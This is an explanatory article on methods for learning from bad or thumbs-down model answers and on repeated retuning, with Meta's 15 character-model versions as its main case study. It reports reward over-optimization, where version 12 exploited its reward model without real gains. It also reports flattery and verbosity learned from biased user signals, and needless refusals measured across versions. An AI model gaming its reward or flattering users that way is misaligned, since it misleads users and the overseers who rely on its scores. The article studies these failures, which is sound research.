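The thumbs-down on the tenant's first email shows that something was wrong with it, but not what a good email would have contained. A company can discard the email and train on highly rated answers, have a person or a model rewrite it, pair it with a better answer, or use it alone as an example to avoid. These methods differ in what they need besides the rating and in how much harm a wrong rating does.

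### Training only on the best answers

OpenAI used the simplest method, which it called FeedME, for models it sold in 2022. It described FeedME as supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that reviewers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Model answers rated 6 or lower were not used. Many outside researchers assumed that the InstructGPT models they were using, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, had been trained with the RLHF procedure in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI's model index later showed that both were trained with FeedME, and that text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, was the one trained with RLHF.

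It is hard to go badly wrong with FeedME, because it trains the model only on text that somebody approved. But it can use only prompts that some model already answers well. If every draft of the tenant's email cites the 14-day law, a careful reviewer will give none of them a 7, and the prompt will drop out of training. A careless reviewer will give one of them a 7, and the model will learn to cite the law.

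RLHF also learns from the answers that people ranked lower. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, with text-davinci-002 on classifying 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. The RLHF model was more than 30% more accurate when given only the instruction, but slightly less accurate, at 87.2% against 91.6%, when also given four worked examples. It also wrote about 65% more text, and its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words instead of 23. Scale supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in the result, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. The InstructGPT paper has cleaner evidence: reviewers preferred its RLHF model to one trained only to copy written answers. However, the training data for that second model included no top-rated model answers, so the comparison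 wasn't quite a test of FeedME.

### Rewriting an answer from written criticism

Rewriting a low-rated answer keeps the difficult prompt in the training data. Meta's reviewers rewrite answers by hand, which is slow. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) had people write only the criticism and a model do the rewriting, a method they call imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

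Researchers turned failed answers to short Python exercises into training data. A model attempted each exercise, and tests identified the attempts that failed. People then commented on the failed code. For example, if a function was supposed to add up every other number in a list but added up all of them, the comment might point this out and explain how to skip alternate numbers. A second model used the comment to rewrite the code. The researchers ran the tests again, kept only the rewrites that passed, and trained the original model to produce them from the exercise alone.

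The retrained model solved 36% of the test exercises at the first attempt, compared with 26% before. Training the original model instead on the correct solutions supplied with the exercises lowered its score to 22%, and training on repairs written by people also did worse than ILF. The test had only 100 exercises, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) also found that training a model on its own revisions of flawed summaries worked better than training it on human-written summaries, even though the human ones were of higher quality. The paper attributes this to the revisions being closer to what the model would write anyway, which lets it imitate them more faithfully. At the time, only models with 175 billion parameters could use written feedback accurately, but Jin and colleagues have since used a model with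 8 billion.

The tests were important to the coding experiment because they removed any rewrite that didn't work, but no program can check whether an email to a landlord is right.

### JUICER, an early test in conversation

*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) used a trained classifier in place of such tests. Its system, JUICER, improved a chatbot far weaker than today's, but the study is still one of the clearest experiments on turning bad answers into training data because the researchers measured each step separately.

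The researchers started with conversations between crowdworkers and chatbots that could search the internet. The crowdworkers had marked each reply as good or bad, explained in their next message what was wrong with the bad ones, and written better versions of some. Users of a real product rate far fewer replies, so the researchers kept the marks and corrections for only 20% of the replies (7,768) and hid the rest. They kept all the written explanations because they assumed that dissatisfied users usually say what is wrong.

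The first step was to train a satisfaction classifier to predict whether a reply was good. It was about 75% accurate when it saw only the conversation and the reply, and about 95% accurate when it also saw the user's next message. The next message helped so much because a complaint followed every bad reply in this dataset. On 923 replies from real conversations with BlenderBot 3, where users did not have to complain, the same classifier was 57% accurate without the next message and 60% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

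The researchers then trained a reply corrector, which takes the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint and writes a better reply. Its training data consisted of 1,376 corrections written by people and exchanges in which the chatbot had followed a bad reply with a good one. The researchers scored the corrector from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with human corrections. Including the complaint in the input raised the score from 18.4 to 20.2. Including the chatbot's own recoveries in the training data raised it more, from 16.2 to 20.2.

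In one example, a user asked which two sides fought in the Wars of the Roses, and the chatbot said the English and the French. The user objected that the search results said something different. The corrector replied that the sides were the families of York and Lancaster. It had the right search results in its input, but a corrector working on the tenant's email would not have had the relevant law unless someone looked it up.

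The classifier next labeled the 80% of replies whose marks the researchers had hidden. For each bad reply, the corrector generated 60 candidates, and the classifier picked the one it scored highest. More than 99% of the bad replies had at least one candidate that the classifier accepted, but this is weak evidence that the corrections were good. No user had responded to the candidates, so the classifier lacked the information that had raised its accuracy to 95%. Generating 60 candidates also makes it more likely that the classifier will accept a bad one. If a classifier wrongly accepts only 5% of bad candidates, and its errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of accepting at least one in a batch of 60 bad candidates.

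Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", don't help a corrector because they identify a bad reply without suggesting a better one. JUICER therefore kept a correction only if the complaint was close in meaning to the chatbot's next reply, which the researchers took as a sign that the chatbot had been able to act on the complaint. About 62% of cases passed this filter.

Finally, they retrained the chatbot, BlenderBot 2, on the human corrections, the new corrections and the replies that the classifier had labelled good. Another version used a design called DIRECTOR to learn from the bad replies too. DIRECTOR learns to distinguish the words of good replies from those of bad ones and steers away from the bad ones as it writes. Crowdworkers then chatted with the models, judged each reply and rated the whole conversation.

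| Training data | Good replies | Conversation rating (out of 5) | Word overlap, familiar topics | Word overlap, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 33.2% | 3.09 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Human corrections only | 39.4% | 2.89 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| JUICER without the corrector's replies | not reported | not reported | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| JUICER without the filter | 41.4% | 3.08 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
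| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| JUICER, with bad replies as negatives | 45.5% | 3.34 | 16.7 | 17.7 |

The share of good replies rose by 12.3 percentage points. Corrections written by people accounted for half of that (6.2 points), JUICER's automatic labels and rewrites added 2.5 points, and using the bad replies as negative examples added 3.6. The filter made almost no difference. Crowdworkers marked more of the basic JUICER model's individual replies as good than the original model's, but they rated its conversations no higher. Only the version that used negative examples improved on both measures. It came close to the best model trained with all the hidden labels, which gave good replies 47.0% of the time.

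These results support converting bad answers into training data, but they were obtained under favorable conditions. Shi, Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not explain every bad reply, which would make the classifier less accurate and might make the later steps work less well.

### Pairing the bad answer with a better one

DPO also learns from both the bad answer and its replacement, but without a classifier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the RLHF objective, whose ideal solution ties the change in the odds between two answers to the difference in their rewards. One can therefore work backwards from the change in odds to the rewards:

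r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(new(A) / old(A)) − log(new(B) / old(B))]

Here new(A) is the probability that the new model gives to answer A, and old(A) is the probability that the old model gave it. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for a pair:

loss = −log σ(β × log(new(preferred) / old(preferred)) − β × log(new(rejected) / old(rejected)))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the model's own probabilities in place of a reward model, which makes training simpler and, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), more stable. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF on summaries and dialogue.

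Suppose the short email is the preferred answer, the long one is the rejected answer, and β is 0.1. Before training, the new model is identical to the old one, so both logarithms are zero. σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The gradient pushes the log-probability of the short email up and that of the long email down, each with a force of

β × (1 − σ(margin))

where the margin is the whole expression inside σ. At the start the force is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05.

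Now suppose one update makes the short email 2.7 times as probable as before and the long email 2.7 times less probable. The logarithms become +1 and −1, the margin is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and σ(0.2) is 0.55. The loss falls to 0.60, and the force of the next update is 0.045. When the margin reaches 1, the force will be 0.027. Training thus gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly and more to those it ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

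The loss depends only on how much the probability of one answer changes relative to the other. If the short email had become 2.7 times less probable and the long one 20 times less probable, the loss would have fallen by the same amount. The model would then produce both emails less often and produce others, which nobody has judged, more often.

The pair also doesn't train the model to stop citing the 14-day law, since both emails cite it. A pair could do that only if the preferred email left the law out, and ideally changed little else. If the rewriter also added a friendlier greeting, training would reward the greeting too.

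### Using the bad answer on its own

A thumbs-down comes with no second answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that needs only single answers labeled good or bad. The full name, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, refers to two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. If r is log(new(answer) / old(answer)), the loss can be written as

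loss for a good answer = w_good × σ(β × (z − r))

loss for a bad answer = w_bad × σ(β × (r − z))

Training lowers the loss by raising r for good answers and reducing r for bad ones. The reference point z estimates how far the new model has drifted from the old one overall. The program calculates z by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts and checking whether those answers have become more probable. If the model made the tenant's short email more likely whatever anyone asked, z would rise along with r and the loss would not fall.

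The two weights compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best to give the good answers a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad answers. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, each good answer would therefore count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one.

To compare KTO with DPO, the researchers split preference pairs into separate good and bad answers. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on school-level math problems after KTO, compared with 40.0% after DPO. When the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers, a KTO model still beat one trained by DPO on the full set of pairs. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt for KTO, so that no pairs remained. GPT-4 rated the KTO model's answers better than the reference answers 63% of the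 time, compared with 60% for DPO, although KTO had 72% less data. The margins of error, nearly 4 points each way, overlap.

KTO's results are encouraging because companies collect far more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than paired comparisons. *MR-Align* (2025) has since built on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. But in the comparisons with DPO, answers were labeled bad only because someone had preferred another answer, and even the most unbalanced training set had one good answer for every ten bad ones. Without any good examples, penalizing the tenant's 350-word email could make either the 80-word version or a 400-word one more likely.

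### When reviewers flag the wrong answers

All four methods depend on accurate ratings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are bad, and reviewers flag 80% of the bad answers (160) and 10% of the good ones (80). They have judged 88% of the answers correctly, but a third of the 240 answers they flagged are good, and 40 of the 760 they passed are bad.

If the company discards the answers that reviewers flagged, the share of bad answers falls from 20% to about 5%, and only a tenth of the good answers are lost. But failures usually cluster. If 100 of the prompts are about tenancy law and the model got 90 of them wrong, the reviewers will remove 72 of the bad answers and one of the good ones. That leaves 18 bad answers and 9 good ones, so two-thirds of the tenancy law answers the model is trained on will be wrong.

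Rewriting keeps those prompts but sends 80 good answers for repair. A person may notice that these answers need no changes, but a model told that an answer is bad may change it anyway. If the rewriter fixes 70% of the bad answers and spoils 15% of the good ones, 60 of the 240 rewrites will be bad (48 not fixed and 12 spoiled). Adding the 40 bad answers that the reviewers missed gives 100 in 1,000, about twice the share that discarding leaves. Rewriting is the better choice only if the rewriter is good or keeping the difficult prompts matters more than avoiding the extra errors.

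DPO can tolerate a wrong flag if the replacement is even better than the original, because the pair still trains the model toward the better answer. Suppose half of the 80 replacements are worse than the originals, so 40 of the 240 pairs, or one in six, are reversed. As the model improves, each reversed pair gains more influence than a correct one. A correct pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, while a reversed pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. Correct pairs can still outweigh the reversed ones if both concern the same kind of answer, but not if nearly all the mistakes fall on one kind, such as correct refusals.

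KTO treats the 80 good answers as bad and has no replacement answers to reduce the effect of the mistake. Its loss offers some protection, because the strength of each update is proportional to σ × (1 − σ), which is largest at the reference point and shrinks on both sides. If the model has already learned that an answer is good by a margin of 5, a "bad" label has less than 3% of the effect it would have had at the start. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that training therefore largely ignores both labels that look like mistakes and correct labels that are hard to learn. At the start of training, every answer is at the reference point, so wrong labels count as much as right ones.

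The rule for balancing the weights can make the problem worse. With 760 passed answers and 240 flagged ones, each flag counts between 2.1 and 3.2 times as much as a pass. If the mistakes are spread evenly, this does little harm, because the 720 passes on good answers still outweigh the 80 flags. But if 100 of the good answers corrected a user's false belief and reviewers wrongly flagged 60 of them, those flags would carry as much weight as 127 to 190 passes, against only 40 actual passes, and the model would learn to stop correcting people.

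Having a second reviewer check only the 240 flagged answers would be a cheap safeguard. With the same error rates, the second reviewer would flag 128 of the bad answers and 8 of the good ones. The company could treat only those 136 as bad, which would cut the error rate from 33% to 6%, and leave the 104 disputed answers out of training. This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If neither checks the tenancy law, the second review will miss the same emails as the first.

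### Separating a correction from one user's taste

Even when an answer is correctly flagged, the user's complaint may reflect only that user's taste. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) presents SLIFT, a system meant to separate such complaints from real corrections. It splits a user's message into single points and compares each one with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer would have to meet it, and a "Spec" if it is compatible with the request but optional. Everything else is "Null", including new requests and vague displeasure.

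The tenant had asked for a "short, firm email", so "shorter" is a Fix, and "stop apologising" probably is too. A request for bullet points would be a Spec, and a request for a poem about landlords would be Null. Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points in a sample of real conversations as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. By this measure, most of what users write after an answer shouldn't change how the model responds to everyone.

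SLIFT trains two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model. The first, the Generalist, learns from Fixes through a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation. Li and colleagues avoid full rewrites here because models tend to change more than the complaint requires. The second, the Specialist, learns from Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either accepts the answer or suggests a specific change, which the Generalist makes. The system can therefore follow a preference for bullet points where they would help, without using them by default.

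The researchers trained two models on 15,000 real interactions and compared SLIFT with simpler methods. Two of these simpler methods had the model rewrite each logged answer using the user's next message. One then trained the model to copy the rewrite, and the other used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrite to the original.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, IFEval | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Ministral3-14B, IFEval | Ministral3-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
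|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Copying the rewrites | 81.8 | 43.4 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| DPO, rewrite preferred to original | 82.0 | 43.8 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| Self-distillation on the whole message | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| SLIFT, Fixes only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| SLIFT, Fixes and Specs both as defaults | 82.9 | 44.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| SLIFT, complete | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

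Both ways of training on rewrites made the models slightly worse, which is a good reason for companies to doubt any plan to turn every complaint into a rewrite. SLIFT raised both models' IFEval scores by nearly four points. This is the best evidence for SLIFT because a program grades IFEval. Scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, hardly changed.

However, these results may understate how well the simpler methods can work. Li and colleagues ran DPO for up to eight passes through the data, at a learning rate a thousand times the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for models of about this size. Adapters usually tolerate higher rates than full models do, but a lower rate or fewer passes might have worked better. Self-distillation had improved Qwen3-8B when Kleine Buening and colleagues first selected conversations that showed signs of feedback. In Li and colleagues' data, a language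 model judged only 50% of users' messages to be relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 97% of messages from simulated users. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate what a company can learn from its own logs.

Qwen3-8B lost most of its gain from Fixes when the Generalist was also trained on Specs, which turned tastes into defaults, but Ministral3-14B was unaffected. Learning when to leave an answer alone mattered much more. When the researchers trained the Specialist only on cases that needed a change, IFEval scores fell to 72.2 and 57.6, well below the untrained models' scores.

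The sorting is fairly reliable. Another language model agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels on real feedback, although it judged about 9% of the supposed Fixes to be only matters of taste. A harder problem is that the sorting model is told to check whether a valid answer would have to meet the user's point, but not whether the point is true. If the tenant had wrongly insisted that the law allowed only seven days, a model that couldn't look up the law might have classed that as a Fix, and training would then have spread the error to all users.

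## Whether gains last when the model is retuned again and again

The users who receive that error will supply the prompts, ratings and complaints for the next round of training. Some may notice the mistake and complain, which gives the company a chance to remove it. Others may rate the answer highly. Whether repeated retuning corrects mistakes or compounds them therefore depends on who judges each new version's answers and what the company checks before release.

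### Fifteen versions at Meta

The most detailed public evidence comes from Nie and colleagues, whose team built 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven preceded the public launch on 29 July 2024. The other eight reached users between August 2024 and March 2025, about one a month.

Each round began with conversations from the public ("user traffic") and from contractors, researchers and content specialists who used the model through a company tool ("internal traffic"). Reviewers ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were and rewrote poor ones. Some judged the last answer in a finished conversation, while others chatted with a character and judged each reply as it arrived. Separately, reviewers mildly provoked the characters to see whether they would abandon their assigned personalities.

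The engineers then trained reward models on all the comparisons they had collected so far, and trained a new chat model in three stages. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's general-purpose model, mostly on high-scoring answers to recent prompts, mixing in Llama's own training examples to protect its general abilities. They then used a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems. The last stage was reinforcement learning on real prompts. Since each round started from Llama rather than the previous version, one round influenced the next mainly through the data and the reward models.

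Before the launch, reviewers preferred each version to the one before it only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, but these small gains seem to have accumulated. Against GPT-4o, a common opponent, the win rate rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7. Combining the five steps with the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a similar figure for version 7, about 44.7%. The reward models rated each new version above the last more often than the reviewers did, 53.6% to 57.6% of the time.

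After the launch, Meta ran a week-long A/B test of each version. The table gives the changes in engagement and how often the reward model scored the new version's answer above the old one's.

| Version and release date | Reward model win rate, user traffic | Reward model win rate, internal traffic | Change in engagement breadth | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, August 2024 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
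| 9, September 2024 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10, September 2024 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11, October 2024 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12, November 2024 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13, January 2025 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14, February 2025 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15, March 2025 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Meta's headline result is that seven of eight releases gained. This is true of breadth and depth separately, but version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Both measures rose by more than their margins of error in four releases, versions 10, 11, 13 and 14.

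If all the changes in breadth had lasted, they would compound to a gain of about 21%. The tests can't show whether they lasted, because each one compared a new version with the current one for a week. Users may have responded partly to the novelty of each new version. A direct test of version 15 against version 8 would have settled much of this, but Meta doesn't report one. Total engagement rose over the nine months, but Nie and colleagues say the growth was not entirely due to the model.

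New features also account for some of the gains. In version 9, the characters began making pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%, about the same as the gain from the whole release. In version 10, they began sending pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main cause of that version's gain.

These engagement figures don't measure whether the characters' statements were accurate or whether people benefited from the conversations. A false statement that kept someone chatting would have improved the figures.

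### Version 12

On user traffic, version 12 had the best reward model score of any release, winning 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor. But breadth didn't change, and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error that barely excluded zero. On internal traffic, version 12 won only 43.7% of the same kind of comparisons, which suggested it was worse than version 11.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The language model had learned to score well on one population of prompts without becoming more engaging in general. A second kind of reward model, which compares two answers instead of scoring each alone, also favored version 12, by 66.8%. It was trained on similar labels, so it was not much of a safeguard.

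They also describe a surge of emoji in versions 11 and 12, which they later reduced by changing the instructions to reviewers and the mix of data. But the paper's table of results shows emoji in 15.9% and 16.7% of those versions' answers, down from 20.2% in version 10, so the surge may have appeared on a different set of prompts.

Ordered from lowest to highest reward model win rate on user traffic, the releases changed engagement breadth by −0.4%, 1.7%, 0.4%, 2.1%, 2.1%, 4.5%, 8.8% and 0.05%. The gain generally grew with the win rate up to 68%, then almost disappeared at 71%. This pattern is consistent with over-optimization, but only one release lies beyond the peak and the reward model changed between rounds.

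Meta responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Its own results give the rule little support. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth with a win rate of 68.1%, and version 11 did well with 66.5%. Nie and colleagues write that the versions after 12 kept to the limit, but version 14 exceeded it.

Their other warning sign, a gap between the two kinds of traffic, fits the results better. Version 12 scored 27 points higher on user traffic than on internal traffic, and version 14 had the next largest gap in that direction, at 11 points. One failure is too few to establish either rule, but the rule based on the gap has a clearer rationale, since a real improvement should show up on prompts from more than one source. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, similarly advises engineers to look for answers with unusually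 high rewards but weak independent support.

### Why the score and the goal diverge

Over-optimization is hard to measure with human judgments because tracking true quality throughout training takes many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the large model, then optimized answers against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

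When they simply picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the true score followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL(new model, old model)

Here d measures how far the answers have drifted from the old model's, α is the early gain per unit of drift, and β is how quickly the reward model becomes misleading. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d × (α − β × log d), which also rises and then falls.

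Gao and colleagues distinguish several reasons for such a gap, and two matter most here. The first is noise. Picking the answer with the highest score partly selects for scores that are too high by chance, so the real improvement is smaller than the improvement in score. This may be why Meta's reward models showed a larger gain than its reviewers did before the launch. But ordinary random noise shrinks the gain without turning it into a loss.

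The fall comes mostly from answers unlike any that people have judged. Suppose reviewers saw pairs of emails to landlords, each email 80 to 350 words long, and always preferred the shorter one. A reward model could learn that shorter is always better, and hard enough training would then produce a five-word email.

New labels can fix this, because reviewers who see five-word emails will reject them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a company covers the same total drift d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true score rises by

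β × d × log k

Two rounds add 0.69 × βd, four add 1.39 × βd and eight add 2.08 × βd, so the company has to double the number of rounds for each further gain of 0.69 × βd. The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the total drift is the sum of the drift in each round.

More rounds don't remove the losses from noise. The estimate also excludes mistakes by the judges, because Gao and colleagues treated the large reward model's outputs as correct by definition.

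Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) directly tested the benefit of repeated rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Heavy training made the true score collapse after a single round, but the score stayed positive after four. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained whatever they tried.

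Repeated retuning was more reliable when researchers trained the reward model on all the labels from every round, rather than on a sample of them or only the latest ones. It was also more reliable when they restarted each round from the original model instead of continuing from the latest one. When they continued from an over-optimized model, it didn't recover, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the old and new models' weights helped on average, but the worst cases still didn't recover.

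Meta pools its labels and starts each round from Llama, which may help explain how it recovered from version 12 within one release. But restarting makes each round repeat work the last one had already done, which limits how far the model can improve. The models in this experiment were also tiny, and the simulated judge was far more consistent than people are.

A company could try to avoid over-optimization by buying more labels, but the returns shrink quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the improvement from M comparisons:

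gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed drift from the old model, measured as KL divergence. σ is the spread in true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra drift raises the ceiling only until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, more drift brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Doubling the data from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only a few percent.

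Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted curve with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than by people. The curve fitted the best achievable true scores closely, and far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a chat model. Their formula also assumes that the company chooses its comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover a loop that collects new ones on each improved model. The result is a reason to doubt the value of adding ever more labels on old answers.

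### Reward models go out of date

Meta's records show how quickly old labels become less useful. Nie and colleagues trained reward models at four dates in late 2024, each on all the comparisons collected by then. They measured how often each model correctly predicted the reviewers' choices in four batches. The table gives the results for interactive chats, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

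| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September model did no better than chance on October's interactive chats. It did somewhat better on finished conversations, where its accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2% on the next. Each retraining restored accuracy on the newest batch with little or no loss on the older ones. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to the instructions for reviewers, which they kept as constant as they could. If the company had changed its standard every month, the pooled labels would have contradicted one another.

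The chat model's drift could explain the decay, but the product was changing too, and pairs of answers may become harder to tell apart as both improve. Nie and colleagues also don't say whether they tested each reward model on comparisons held out from its training. If they didn't, some of the high scores on familiar batches reflect memorization, and the true decay is smaller.

Researchers had anticipated this problem by 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a single run. They found that fresh labels mattered for summaries but not for simple changes of style. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a cheaper method, which retrains the reward model on the old labels but gives more weight to answers that the current model is likely to write. This improved results in summarization and chat,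 but reweighting can't supply judgments on kinds of answers that nobody has rated.

Prompts also become outdated. In another A/B test, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts produced 1.6% more breadth and 10.6% more depth. That difference in depth is larger than the entire gain from most of the releases. A prompt here includes the conversation so far, so old prompts contain replies that the current model would no longer write, and training on them prepares it for conversations that no longer happen.

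Disagreement between reviewers can hide most of a new reward model's improvement. Nie and colleagues had three reviewers judge each pair in one set of comparisons. They then tested reward models against one reviewer's choice, picked at random, and again on only the pairs where all three agreed. Training on the new data raised the main reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2% when measured against single choices, but from 66.8% to about 71% when measured against unanimous ones.

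Reward models trained on one random label per pair did about as well as those trained only on pairs with unanimous labels. A company with a limited budget should therefore use its repeat reviews on the test set. Nie and colleagues caution that this may not hold for factual work, where the majority can be wrong rather than just have different tastes.

### What one version passes to the next

Although Meta restarted from Llama, the new model still picked up previous versions' habits from the conversations in its training data. Nie and colleagues showed this by removing every emoji from the text given to the reward model, so that it couldn't reward them. The chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per answer over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because it was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, which previous versions had written.

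The same mechanism can reinforce stock phrases. At one stage, "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of answers and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Correcting the reward model alone would have addressed only part of the cause. Meta used a program to remove such phrases from both the training prompts and the example answers, which cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

User signals could have carried biases forward in a similar way, and Nie and colleagues found four in theirs. As with "love" reactions, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the friendly end of a chat, which favored flattery. A signal model could also score well just by recognizing the kind of conversation. Users often left clarifying questions unrated but gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so the models learned to favor long answers over questions. The models also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the latest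 answer.

After version 12, Nie and colleagues used the signals only to help rank candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning. This limits the damage from a biased signal, because it affects only the choice among answers the model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning would keep searching for new answers that score well on it.

Repeated rounds also reduced faults that somebody had noticed and begun to measure. The rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, according to an LLM judge. On user traffic, needless refusals fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, before rising to 20.4% in version 15. Users who wrote in Hindi often got replies in English, partly because the reward model was biased towards English. Extra preference pairs and examples cut this failure from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult cases.

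Abilities that mattered little to engagement declined more. By version 7, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Llama model. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, it was 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less, from 83.6% to 79.5%.

Some scores recovered in later rounds. MATH rose from 35.4% in version 2 to 58.7% by version 14, and MMLU rose slightly above Llama's score, but MBPP fell to 55.8%. People chatting with an AI character seldom ask for Python code, so neither the reviewers nor the A/B tests would have detected that decline.

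### Nightly retuning without reviewers

Meta had people judging answers in every round and tested each version before it replaced the last. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated what can happen without either safeguard. Each simulated day, a small language model attempted 30 tasks and a judge picked the attempts worth learning from. Each night, a program trained an adapter on those attempts, and the result went straight into use the next morning. Kongsilp ran the simulation 127 times with different judges, for up to a simulated year.

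Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a customer wants. On a fixed test scored from 0 to 100, the untrained model got about 13. When its attempts were judged by the true outcome of each purchase, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 after a week and then fell to 27 by day 14. Runs where it could also read the customer's comments ended at 23.

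The model didn't recover with more time. In five runs that each lasted a year, the model that judged itself with the customer's comments peaked at around 52 on day 6, was back near its starting level by day 14 and finished the year at 5. The only year-long run with true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, and all four declined in the second week.

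The next experiments used a separate model to interpret customers' reactions. It had no information about the purchase, and nightly training didn't change it. To make the customers more realistic, Kongsilp had some of them give up politely after a failure. One wrote "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" when the model being trained had bought nothing. An early version of the separate model interpreted this as full approval. In three of five runs, training on one to three such misread replies on the first night was enough to reduce the score almost to zero, and it never recovered.

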